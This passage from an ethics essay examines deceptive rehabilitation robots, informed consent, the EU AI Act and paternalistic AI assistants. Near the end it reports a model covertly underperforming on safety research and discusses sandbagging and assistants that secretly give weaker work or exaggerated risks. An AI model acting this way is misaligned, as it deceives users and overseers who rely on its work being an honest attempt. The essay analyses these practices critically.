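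Professional loyalty can also justify much the same duties. Danaher notes that the law imposes a duty of loyalty on some professionals, such as lawyers and trustees, whether or not they are close to the people they serve. Extending this duty to rehabilitation robots and their makers seems more natural than treating the robot as a friend, because patients, like clients, depend on expertise they can't check.

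Sætra doubts that hidden-state deception is so distinctive. A robot that fakes pain also conceals its inability to feel any, so pretending to have one trait always involves hiding another. Sætra considers deception a betrayal when the deceived person expected the truth. In a market where haggling is normal, a seller who starts with an absurd price doesn't betray anyone. But patients expect clinical instruments to be accurate, so on this view a false force reading could betray them as much as a robot falsely saying "I can't" would.

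Public opinion seems closer to Danaher on this point. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) reports a survey in which people accepted a robot's lie about the outside world that spared someone pain, but not lies about its own capabilities. They usually blamed third parties such as the developers. People would therefore probably disapprove of a robot that feigned weakness to make a patient exercise, and blame its developers.

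### Therapists already shade the truth

Deception in medicine predates robots. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) quotes old advice to physicians to work while "concealing most things from the patient", and gives a common justification, that the truth can demoralise people and slow their recovery. Meyers (2021) argues in *Deception and the Clinical Ethicist* that hospital ethicists should sometimes take an active part in deceiving patients and families.

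Meyers also sees no obvious moral difference between lying and deceiving by omission. If he is right, a therapist who deliberately lets a patient misread an accurate score is not morally much better than one who uses a false display. That argument doesn't apply to withholding help, which need not deceive anyone.

Being common doesn't justify a practice, and customs change. The Sharkeys point out that lying to dying patients was once normal and is now unusual.

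The case for carers lying to patients is strongest in dementia care. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranking by Dresser that runs from distraction, through going along with a mistaken belief, to outright lies. Lies are justified only as a last resort, to protect the person from physical or psychological harm. One man's wife became upset whenever he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping. According to Pacific Standard, a centre for older people in Düsseldorf put up a bus stop where no bus stops. Residents with dementia who wander off wait there until someone gently invites them back inside.

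Wang and colleagues report that researchers also want carers to consider a person's mental capacities and chance of recovery before deceiving them. These considerations count against deceiving many stroke patients. The man's wife may not remember why he left or when he will be back, but a stroke patient who can follow an explanation and remember it a week later can usually be motivated without a lie.

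A machine can also deceive a patient far more often than any therapist could. If each of the 1,060 movements in a FINGER session came with a false reading, a patient would see 9,540 false readings in nine sessions, whereas a therapist who told one kind lie per session would tell nine. The therapist could stop on seeing that the patient was in pain or losing heart, but software would continue unless its designers had anticipated the problem.

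The philosopher Sissela Bok warned of the "cumulative harm" that lies can do even when each seems minor. Sætra similarly argues that people who lose trust in one source often become more suspicious in general, so deceptive robots could eventually make people trust one another less. This is a hypothesis, and he calls for research to test it. It is easier to believe that patients would have reason to doubt all rehabilitation robots, including the accurate ones, if they learned that some under-report force on purpose.

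Software has some advantages over a therapist who often tells white lies. The manufacturer can limit how much the software distorts a reading, record every false reading and let outsiders inspect the records. Isaac told Gizmodo that he didn't see why a lying robot should be more frightening than a lying person. With those safeguards, the robot might be less frightening.

Kind lies can increase trust, as they did in experiments by Levine and Schweitzer that Sætra cites. But Levine and Schweitzer also distinguish trust in someone's goodwill from trust in their honesty. A patient might finish therapy sure that everyone involved wanted the best for her, and still not believe the next machine that tells her how strong she is.

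## Consent and the law

A patient who has agreed in advance to some false readings from a robot has less reason to object when she learns of them. But designers usually want the false readings to go unnoticed, which makes it hard to tell her what she is agreeing to.

Consent is informed only if the patient is capable of making the decision, is told the facts that matter to it, understands them and chooses freely. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about reasonable alternatives and about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant. The court allowed a narrow exception for information that would seriously harm the patient's health, but doctors can't use it to prevent a choice they think is bad for the patient.

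By that standard, a therapist could hardly keep quiet about a false force reading. The woman who always stops at 10 newtons uses the number to decide when to rest, and she would presumably want to know that there are honest ways to get her to push harder. A therapist who said nothing because the woman might do less if she knew would be relying on the kind of reason the court ruled out.

Withholding help puts much less strain on consent, because the therapist can explain the whole rule beforehand.

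### Four arrangements

A therapist who wanted to use the false display could explain it fully, get general permission for it, reveal it afterwards or presume that the patient would agree.

With full disclosure, the therapist might say, "The screen will show 70% of your true force." The patient could then work out that a reading of 10 means about 14, so the display would no longer deceive her. Nobody knows whether she would push as hard as if she believed the number.

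*Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005) recommends authorised deception for placebo studies. Under this approach, researchers tell volunteers before the study that its description is deliberately inaccurate in some respects, and promise to explain the inaccuracies at the end. Volunteers don't learn beforehand which parts are inaccurate, but they can refuse to take part. Researchers may not use the deception to hide risks that would affect a person's willingness to volunteer.

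United States research rules contain a similar idea. They exempt some brief, harmless behavioural studies of adults from most requirements. If a study misleads participants about its nature or purposes, the exemption applies only if they agreed in advance to be misled or kept unaware.

Some evidence suggests that warning people they may be deceived needn't ruin an experiment. Martin and Katz (2010) compared placebo pain relief in people who had authorised deception and people who hadn't, and found no difference in the amount of relief. Their participants had pain induced in a laboratory, though, and weren't spending weeks in treatment.

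Authorised deception is harder to justify in therapy than in research. An ethics committee reviews a deceptive study before it begins and can ask whether an honest design would work. A therapist who uses a false display with a patient outside a study may face no such review. The patient also has more at stake than a volunteer in a one-hour study, because she may plan her life around what she learns about her hand.

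Debriefing, or disclosing a deception afterwards, is common in psychology. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires researchers to explain any deception as early as is feasible and to let participants withdraw their data. It also prohibits deceiving people about research that is likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. A patient who learns the truth after six weeks could withdraw her data, but she would already have spent those weeks pushing harder than she meant to. Debriefing corrects her belief but doesn't let her decide beforehand whether to accept the deception, so it works better as an addition to authorised deception than as a replacement for it.

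Presumed consent relies on a guess that the patient would agree. Doctors reasonably make that guess when someone arrives unconscious after a car crash and treatment can't wait, but they can usually ask a stroke survivor who has come in for hand training. Presumed consent to organ donation depends on a public rule and a register where people can object, whereas a patient can't opt out of a display setting she has never heard of. Her wish to recover is also weak evidence that she would agree to be deceived, since online workers who judged false encouragement in pill sorting mostly opposed it.

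If a therapist uses false readings at all, authorised deception with a full explanation afterwards seems most defensible. Full disclosure is better still if the display still works when patients understand it.

### Placebos given openly

Research on open-label placebos, which are inert treatments that doctors honestly describe as placebos, gives some reason to hope that it would. In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), a trial of 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome, Kaptchuk and colleagues gave some of them placebo pills and explained that such pills can have real effects. After three weeks, 59% of those who took the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of those who got no pills.

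Later trials have found smaller effects on average. Fendel and colleagues (2025) pooled 60 randomised trials and found a standardised effect of 0.35. The effect was 0.39 for self-reported outcomes, such as pain, but only 0.09 for objective outcomes. People in these trials generally knew whether they had received a placebo, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers hoped to hear.

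If telling patients about a placebo preserves mainly its effect on what they report, a patient who knows that a hand robot is using a trick to motivate her might say that she felt stronger without pushing any harder. But a false force display differs from an ordinary placebo because it changes the target the patient is steering towards, so her response may depend less on what she expects.

### Whether a warning would spoil each method

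A patient could receive a general warning about any of the methods robots use to get more effort from users. No published trial seems to have compared warned and unwarned patients over a course of therapy, so the third column of the table is mostly prediction.

| Method | Possible warning | Would it still work? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading help | "The robot will help less as you do more" | Probably | Untested, but slacking seems largely automatic |
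| Under-reported force | "Some readings will be too low" | Perhaps | People in one of Brewer's experiments responded despite a warning |
| Enlarged errors | "The screen will exaggerate your mistakes" | Probably | Untested in patients |
| False praise | "Some of the praise will be undeserved" | Probably less well | A robot that merely suggested it could lie lost people's trust |
| Feigned weakness | "The robot may pretend it can't do something" | Perhaps as a game | Untested in adult patients |

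A warning about deception may weaken the effect of the distorted display less than that of the robot's praise, because the patient needs the display to do the exercise. She has to look at the bar to see whether she has reached the line, and if she can't feel the distortion, she can't correct for it. She can ignore the praise and still do the exercise.

A warning might also wear off. The woman may distrust every number in the first session, but by the tenth she may trust the screen again without thinking. The display would then work better, but only because she had stopped thinking about what she agreed to. A therapist using such a display would have good reason to repeat the warning every week or so, even if the woman then made somewhat less effort.

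Researchers could test most of this in one trial with three groups of patients. Two groups would use the same under-reporting display, but one would be told the exact percentage by which it under-reports and the other would get only a general warning. The third group would use an accurate display with a target that rose openly. If patients who knew the percentage pushed as hard as those given only the warning, there would be no reason to withhold it.

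### A two-sentence consent statement

A consent form for a force-distorting robot could include this statement:

> In some exercises, the screen will show less force than you are really using, to encourage you to push harder. We won't tell you which exercises these are. You can ask us to stop this at any time, and we will show you your true results at the end.

This is short enough to read aloud, and it discloses the deception, its purpose and the direction of the error. A vaguer phrase such as "the readings may be inaccurate" would preserve more of the deception's effect, but the patient couldn't tell whether the robot was overstating her strength. The direction matters because a patient who thinks she may be weaker than the screen shows will make different decisions at home from one who knows she may be stronger.

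However, the statement leaves out most of what the patient would need to judge the offer. It doesn't specify how large the distortion could be, and a patient who imagines a newton or two might object to a display that nearly triples the force she needs. It also doesn't mention that nobody has shown that the false readings improve recovery, or that the therapist could set an honest target instead. The *Montgomery* standard probably requires disclosing that alternative.

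The most serious omission concerns safety. Patients partly judge their effort by the screen, so they need to be told to stop if their hand hurts, whatever number it shows. They should also know that the robot limits the true force and that someone is watching the true figures.

Deception also weakens the patient's right to stop. A patient can normally withdraw from a treatment when she dislikes how it is going, but here she can't tell when the robot is deceiving her. She can only withdraw from the whole program, based on what she imagines the robot is doing. Showing her the true figures each week would give her evidence for that decision, but it would also interrupt the deception.

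Finally, the statement doesn't cover what happens if she asks a direct question. If she is only curious, the therapist could decline to answer until the exercise is over. But if she says she needs to know to decide whether to drive, she should get the true figure at once, because her consent to some false numbers on a screen doesn't extend to a false answer to that question.

### When patients may be unable to consent

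About a third of people who have a stroke develop aphasia, which impairs their ability to speak or understand language but doesn't by itself make them incapable of making decisions. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires others to assume that an adult can make a decision unless a lack of capacity is established, and to take all practicable steps to help them make it. A person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a decision.

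The two-sentence statement would be a poor way to ask someone with aphasia for consent, because its sentences are long and each contains several ideas. A therapist could instead have the patient press a sensor, then show her the true number followed by a smaller one for the same press. The therapist can check that she has understood by asking her to point to the true reading. A nod is weak evidence of understanding, since people with aphasia may say yes to a question they haven't followed.

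If a patient still can't understand that the display may show false readings, the therapist shouldn't treat her agreement to hand training as agreement to those readings, even if she understands the training itself. The simplest solution is to train her with an accurate display, which requires no difficult explanation.

Memory loss is the main difficulty with consent in dementia. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person who can retain information only briefly may still be able to decide. But the deception they authorise continues long after the decision. A man may understand and agree to the arrangement on Monday but have forgotten it by Wednesday, when he believes every number the robot gives him and is in practice in the same position as someone who was never asked.

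A relative or legal representative can sometimes decide for the user, but a relative who does so then has to hide from the user that the robot's numbers are false. A tired carer may also benefit from a robot that keeps the user busy. If the user becomes distressed or keeps trying to leave, staff should treat that as a refusal, even if someone else has signed the consent form.

For young children, parents usually give permission and the child gives assent, which means agreeing as far as they can understand. English law also lets a child under 16 consent to treatment if they understand it well enough. Parental permission is a weaker justification for deception than for most treatments, because the child may see what the robot told them differently when they grow up.

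Pretend play is one way around the problem. A therapist can say, "Let's pretend that the robot doesn't know how to write," and many children will still happily correct its letters. The boy who taught Nao to write may have enjoyed the sessions as a similar kind of pretend play. A false force reading is harder to turn into a game, though a screen could show a dragon that gets heavier each week without showing a number for the child's strength.

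### What professional codes allow

The American Medical Association permits placebos in clinical practice only with the patient's general consent. The doctor needn't say which treatment is the placebo or ask again before each dose. This is close to authorised deception, and a therapist could similarly ask a patient's permission to show some false readings without saying which ones are false. The association also tells doctors not to give a placebo merely to mollify a difficult patient, since that serves the doctor's convenience more than the patient's health. A clinic that used false displays mainly to save its therapists from having to encourage patients would be open to the same criticism.

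The American Physical Therapy Association's 2010 code was stricter, requiring physiotherapists to give truthful, accurate and relevant information and not to make misleading representations. Secretly showing a patient false readings plainly conflicts with that. If she authorised the deception beforehand, the conflict is less clear, because the therapist has told her the truth about the display even though it will later mislead her. In Britain, the Health and Care Professions Council requires physiotherapists to give patients the information they want or need in a way they can understand, so a patient who asks how much force she is really producing has a strong claim to be told.

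These codes bind professionals, so an engineer who sets the display to read low, or a company that sells the robot directly to patients, can ignore them unless some other rule applies.

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The most relevant rule in Europe is Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It bans certain manipulative and deceptive AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the ban, but they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

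The rule applies only when someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate its output, which excludes some of the simplest false displays, such as a screen that always multiplies force by 0.7. A program that learns how far it can distort each patient's readings probably qualifies.

The system must also use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The European Commission describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. A false force reading fits this description fairly well. No human has to intend the deception, because the Commission includes systems that learn to deceive when this improves their performance. If a program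 learns to under-report force because this gets more effort from patients, its maker can't escape the ban by showing that nobody instructed it to do so.

The category of subliminal techniques might even cover some robots that don't deceive users. The Commission's examples include subtle physical sensations that people perceive only unconsciously but can influence their behaviour. A robot that fades its support in steps too small to feel arguably does something similar, though it removes a force rather than adding a hidden signal. If a court accepted the comparison, withholding help in this way could meet this part of the test.

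The technique must then materially distort the person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. The Commission requires a substantial effect, and says an informed decision includes knowing how the system may affect one's behaviour. Slacking isn't a decision, so a robot that only counteracts it may not meet this condition. The woman who keeps pushing because the screen shows 8 is deciding when to stop without the fact that matters most. If she had authorised the false readings, she would know in general terms how they influence her, and the impairment would be smaller.

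Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Commission doesn't usually count bruises or temporary discomfort as significant, but it considers the person's vulnerability, how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible. An injury that would be minor for a healthy adult could be significant for an older or disabled person.

The Commission gives an example close to rehabilitation, a well-being chatbot that leads users to exercise excessively without rest or water. Some users could reasonably be expected to have a heart attack or another serious health problem. The Commission would treat the chatbot as prohibited even if its provider meant well, because the provider hadn't taken suitable precautions. A robot that hid exertion from a patient with a weak heart could be banned for the same reason.

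The ban applies only if all these conditions are met, and the Commission wants it interpreted narrowly. Most finger robots with a firm limit on true force would probably not be banned, because they are unlikely to injure anyone seriously. Displays that exaggerate a patient's performance are more likely to be banned, since a patient who overestimates her grip may fall on the stairs. In either case, the Act does not protect a patient who wanted the truth but suffered no significant harm.

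### Exploiting a disability

Article 5(1)(b) similarly bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. A breach also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision.

The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities could matter for the Carnegie Mellon method, which gave people with duller perception a larger hidden distortion. A system that automatically found and used such a weakness would, fairly literally, be using a disability. But the European Commission defines exploitation as using a vulnerability in a harmful way, so a safe and beneficial version would fall outside the ban.

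The Commission also describes a robot for older people that forces them into activities against their free choice and seriously damages their mental health. It contrasts this with robots that assist people in daily life, which the ban doesn't affect. A home robot that wouldn't fetch a cup until its owner had tried to get it could resemble either, depending on how strongly it pressured its owner and whether the owner could make it stop.

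### What Recital 29 says about rehabilitation

According to the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, the Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation should not affect lawful practices in medical treatment, such as physical rehabilitation. These practices must also meet medical standards. The recital gives explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative as an example of what is required.

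A recital is part of a law's preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create an exception that contradicts them. This recital also doesn't make any practice lawful, so if national medical law forbids a therapist to deceive a patient about how much force she is exerting, that prohibition still applies.

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act's ban on manipulation covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people, with no exception for medicine. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted to add manipulative and deceptive techniques. Its version of Article 5 also exempted AI systems for "approved therapeutical purposes" if the people exposed to them, or their guardians, gave specific informed consent.

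That exemption was in the article itself, so it would have had more legal force than a recital. But it applied only to subliminal techniques. Read literally, it wouldn't have covered a false force reading, even with the patient's consent, because a false reading is deceptive rather than subliminal. The final text instead addressed the subject in the preamble, covered manipulative practices in general, and mentioned consent as an example rather than a requirement.

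The Commission's guidelines partly reverse that last change. They accept that physical rehabilitation may use subliminal AI techniques if it follows the law and medical standards, and they describe explicit consent as "a condition for use". This doesn't fully settle what the patient must consent to. It would be strange if signing a form for "robotic hand training" counted as explicit consent to a hidden technique that the form never mentioned. The Commission's other example of consent supports the stricter reading. The Commission doesn't consider a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques manipulative if it operates transparently and users freely choose it.

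The Commission's guidelines are more lenient toward a chatbot that subliminally steers people to stop smoking. They place it outside the ban, without mentioning consent, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Security training that sends staff fake phishing emails without warning also falls outside the ban because the deception is brief, has a useful purpose and does no significant harm. A therapist who shows a patient one false reading and then immediately reveals the true one does something quite similar.

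A rehabilitation robot can stay outside the ban in two ways. It can be unlikely to cause significant harm, in which case Article 5(1)(a) doesn't require consent, or it can be part of lawful medical treatment, in which case the article probably does require it. The medical passage therefore matters only for deception likely to cause significant harm. Few false force displays of that kind would meet medical standards, so the passage may make very little practical difference for this technology.

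According to the same recital, virtual reality and brain-computer interfaces could make harmful manipulation easier because they give more control over what people perceive. Rehabilitation games use both, including the brain-computer games that fabricate successes.

### Changes in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026. It left the ban on deceptive techniques unchanged but added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

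Under the new ban on intimate images, consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. Recital 29 still mentions only "explicit" consent, and only as an example. The amending regulation also discusses medical images of patients who can't consent, for instance in an emergency, but this applies to intimate images and gives no guidance on deceiving a patient with dementia about her strength.

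The larger change for robot makers is a delay to the Act's extra requirements for high-risk AI systems, which can include AI in medical devices. The European Union postponed these requirements until 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product-safety laws such as those on medical devices. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before then can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The bans in Article 5 apply regardless of the delay.

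The EU AI Act's bans became enforceable in August 2025. About six months later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them. No court seems to have decided how the bans apply to rehabilitation.

### A hand robot at home

Suppose a man who has no therapist buys a hand robot online after his stroke and trains with it at home. The software learns how much it can under-report his force without his noticing and sets the distortion accordingly.

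The manufacturer is responsible under the Act because it put the system on the market. The man has no duties as a user, since the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The exemption would presumably also cover his daughter if she switched on a "motivation mode" in the settings without telling him. A clinic that lent him the robot would have its own duties.

The manufacturer would find it hard to rely on the medical passage in Recital 29. No professional is treating the user, so it is unclear whose medical standards the training follows or who obtained his consent. He may have ticked a box under several pages of terms, which is poor evidence that he understood the robot could show him false readings. The manufacturer would have a better argument if a therapist had prescribed the robot, explained the display and checked his results remotely.

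The manufacturer would therefore probably have to argue that the robot is unlikely to cause significant harm. That is plausible for light finger exercises, but less so at home than in a clinic. At home, nobody notices if the patient's knuckles are swollen or he has trained for three hours, and the screen leads him to think he has done less than he has. The European Commission considers whether a provider could have foreseen the harm and what the provider did to prevent it, so the manufacturer should at least limit the actual force and the length of each session.

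Even if Article 5 doesn't apply, EU rules on medical devices might. They require devices with a measuring function to be accurate enough for their intended purpose, and manufacturers must state the limits of that accuracy. The manufacturer could say that its display is meant to motivate rather than measure, but this would be hard to defend because the screen shows force in newtons.

Consumer law may be the more serious obstacle. If the man pays a monthly subscription and the screen has shown 10 newtons since spring, he may keep paying because he thinks he hasn't recovered. The company then earns money from a false belief that it created, whatever its original motive. EU consumer law prohibits misleading practices that are likely to affect such a purchase, and the Commission points out that the harm doesn't have to be significant.

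An accurate score could cause the same problem. The Commission notes that, under consumer law, even correct information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the customer's decision. A game that keeps his score at 80% by reducing its help as he improves could persuade him that he still needs that help. The company could avoid this by showing, next to each score, how much the robot helped, and by letting him play one round a week with the motor off.

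## What the rehabilitation cases imply for paternalistic AI

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can write an essay, fix a program or plan a diet in seconds. Their makers could also set them to hold something back for the user's own good, and rehabilitation robots might seem to show that this is acceptable. The argument from precedent runs as follows:

1. A rehabilitation robot may withhold help from a patient, or mislead her, to get her to make an effort.
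2. An AI tutor, coach or assistant stands in the same position towards its user.
3. Therefore, it may withhold help from the user, or mislead them, for the same purpose.

The first premise combines a claim about withholding help with a claim about deceiving patients. Trials give modest support to withholding help, which needs no deception, but nobody has shown that misleading patients improves their recovery. The rehabilitation cases are therefore a weak precedent for deception, even before anyone extends them to software.

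### What the clinic has and an assistant lacks

The second premise, that the user benefits from extra effort, is false for most of what people do with a general assistant. A stroke patient wants to get better at moving her hand, but someone who asks an assistant to translate a letter from her landlord only wants to know what it says. Like the user of a page-turning robot, she gains nothing from extra effort.

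*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, makes a similar distinction. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and such reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. The case is different if the person has said that they want to improve their own skills.

Four other features of rehabilitation make it easier to justify pushing a patient to try harder. The table compares a hand robot in a clinic with three kinds of AI system.

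| Feature | Hand robot | School tutor | Health coach | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants to improve | Yes | Sometimes, though the school always wants it | Usually | Depends on the request |
| Someone can measure the result | Yes | Yes, with exams | Exercise yes, prevented illness no | Rarely |
| The task and period are limited | Yes | Yes | The task is, the period isn't | No |
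| A professional supervises | Therapist | Teacher | Usually nobody | Nobody |
| The user can stop it | Yes, if she knows about it | If the school allows it | Yes, if he knows about it | Yes, if they know about it |

A general assistant reliably has only the last feature, and only when the user knows what the assistant is doing. Users can close the chat window or ask for a straight answer, but they won't think to if they believe they already have a straight answer.

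General-purpose AI assistants aren't limited to one task the way rehabilitation robots are, and this matters more for deception than for withholding help. A false force reading from a robot mostly affects what a patient believes about one hand. But people ask the same AI assistant about their medicines, savings and marriage, sometimes for years, so a false belief from one conversation can shape a decision in another.

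### A tutor that gives hints

The school tutor resembles the hand robot most closely and has the best evidence. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025, reports a randomised trial of two versions of a mathematics tutor. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students from about fifty ninth-, tenth- and eleventh-grade classrooms at a large high school in Turkey. Its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

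One group practised with only textbooks and class notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT and gave answers on request. The third used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, which was among the strongest models available at the time.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. Everyone then took an exam without the programs. The GPT Base group's grades were 17% lower than those of students who had never had access, a harm that GPT Tutor largely avoided. Bastani and colleagues found that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

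This resembles the treadmill experiment in which a robot reduced its help too slowly, so people walked well without learning much. But GPT Tutor's students, who did far better than the textbook group in practice, did only about as well in the exam. The trial therefore supports not handing out answers, but it gives little reason to expect that hints teach more than a textbook. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, which GPT Base lacked, so some of its advantage over GPT Base may have come from better information rather than from withholding answers.

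The tutor did not have to deceive any student for this to work. A student who asks for the answer and gets a hint can see that it is a hint. The tutor would deceive the student if it claimed not to know the answer. It could instead say, "I know the answer, but try the next step first."

In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released openly labelled versions of the same idea: a study mode in ChatGPT, Guided Learning in Gemini, and a learning mode for Claude. These modes lead a student through a problem with questions and hints. The student chooses the mode, which is some evidence that she wants to learn, and she can leave it when she only needs the answer.

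The mode's obvious weakness is that the students most tempted by a quick answer can switch it off. A school could lock it on, much as a teacher bans calculators from a test. That would be paternalistic, but the students would know about it and could complain.

### Whether AI help makes people give up sooner

Bastani's trial measured how well students did without AI, but not how hard they tried. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that measured both, with 1,222 people recruited online. Participants solved a series of problems either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve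 alone.

Participants could skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying. The table shows the results for the last three problems, after exclusions.

| Task | People | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
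| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, which left a stronger control group. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on easy problems beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

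How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group. This fits the school trial, but the participants chose how to use the AI. Those who asked for answers might have given up sooner anyway, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

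Unlike patients who slack while a robot is helping them, Liu's participants tried less after the help ended, which would be a more serious problem if it lasted. Nobody knows whether it does, because the experiments took about 15 minutes and tested people immediately after the help ended. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI. The control group in the second experiment lost a sidebar too, but theirs held only solutions they had already seen, so losing it may have annoyed them less.

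Liu and colleagues compare current AI assistants unfavourably with a good mentor, who knows when not to help. They think AI can also deprive people of a chance to find out what they are capable of, and that people who don't know this give up more easily. If they are right, that is another reason to be wary of false readings, which keep people from learning what they are capable of even when they have done the work.

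### A coach that exaggerates a risk

Suppose a man of 55 asks a health app to help him get fit, then skips most of his walks. The app estimates his chance of a heart attack in the next ten years at 8% but tells him it is 20%, and he starts walking every day.

He wanted to exercise more, and the app can count his steps. But nobody can tell whether the lie prevented a heart attack, and he is likely to base other decisions on the figure. If he believes his risk is 20%, he might start taking a drug with unpleasant side effects, retire early, call off a trip or walk much too fast. A therapist can correct a false force reading in a minute by having the patient press the sensor again, but this man has no sensor for his risk of a heart attack.

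If his doctor later gives him the true figure, he may stop believing the app, including when it warns him about chest pain. Or he may think walking has cut his risk from 20% to 8% and decide he has done enough.

Fear may not even get him out of the house, since talk of health risks can also demoralise people. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to appeal to emotions and self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The coach could honestly tell him, "Your risk is about one in twelve. You said you wanted to be around for your grandchildren, and walking is one way to improve your chances."

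A user could ask the app to exaggerate a figure when he skips a walk. That would be authorised deception, but he would still need the true figure before making decisions about medicine or money. Without his agreement, and with no clinician involved, the app's maker could hardly rely on the EU AI Act's passage on medical treatment and rehabilitation.

### Weaker work without saying so

An assistant can also withhold help by doing a job badly. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without saying so. Unlike rehabilitation patients, the people it was working for did not need the exercise, but a designer could build the same behaviour into an assistant for the user's benefit. For example, a writing assistant might give a student a deliberately thin essay plan so that she has more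 to add.

Researchers call it sandbagging when a person or a model intentionally hides what it can do. Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, an article about similar behaviour in Claude models, opens with a parent whose small daughter kept asking for raisins. Instead of refusing, the parent told her, "We don't have any more raisins." The child could have protested a refusal or asked her other parent, but she had nothing to argue about if she believed the raisins were gone.

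An adult loses the same options when an assistant hides that it is holding back. If the assistant openly refuses, the user can do the work herself, try another assistant or explain why the request is reasonable. If it presents weak work as its best, she may blame the difficulty of the task or the way she asked. She may also build on the result. An engineer who asks an assistant to test a new safety method and gets a poor test might conclude that the method doesn't work and abandon it.

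A user normally has good reason to take an assistant's work as an honest attempt, so a designer who secretly makes the assistant underperform is deceiving her, even if the assistant says nothing false. This is hidden-state deception, like the robot's false claim that it can't lift a cup. If nobody planned for the assistant to underperform, it is less clear that anyone is deceiving her, but she forms the same false belief.

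The FINGER robot also gives less help than it could, and it doesn't announce each reduction. But its patients know they are there to train, and nobody presents a weaker push from the motor as the strongest available. The student with the thin essay plan thinks she has received help rather than an exercise. If the assistant labelled the plan "three starting points, the rest is up to you", she would know it was incomplete and could ask for more.

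### The companies' rules on honesty

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the rules they want their models to follow. Anthropic's are stricter about honesty than most people's own standards. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to tell even white lies, such as saying that it loves a gift it dislikes. They want honesty to work almost like an absolute rule, though Anthropic's document doesn't make it one.

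Claude may still keep an opinion to itself or choose what to emphasise. Askell and colleagues imagine someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asking whether they could have done something differently. Claude can point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that grief shows how much the person cared, instead of saying that nothing could have helped.

By default, OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) forbids its models to mislead anyone, whether through intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately leaving out facts that would materially change someone's understanding. This rule covers white lies, but an explicit instruction from a developer or user can override it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company wants to hide that its chatbot is based on GPT-4, and OpenAI approves of the chatbot replying that it isn't sure. Anthropic lets companies conceal that their product runs on Claude,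 but doesn't let Claude directly deny being Claude.

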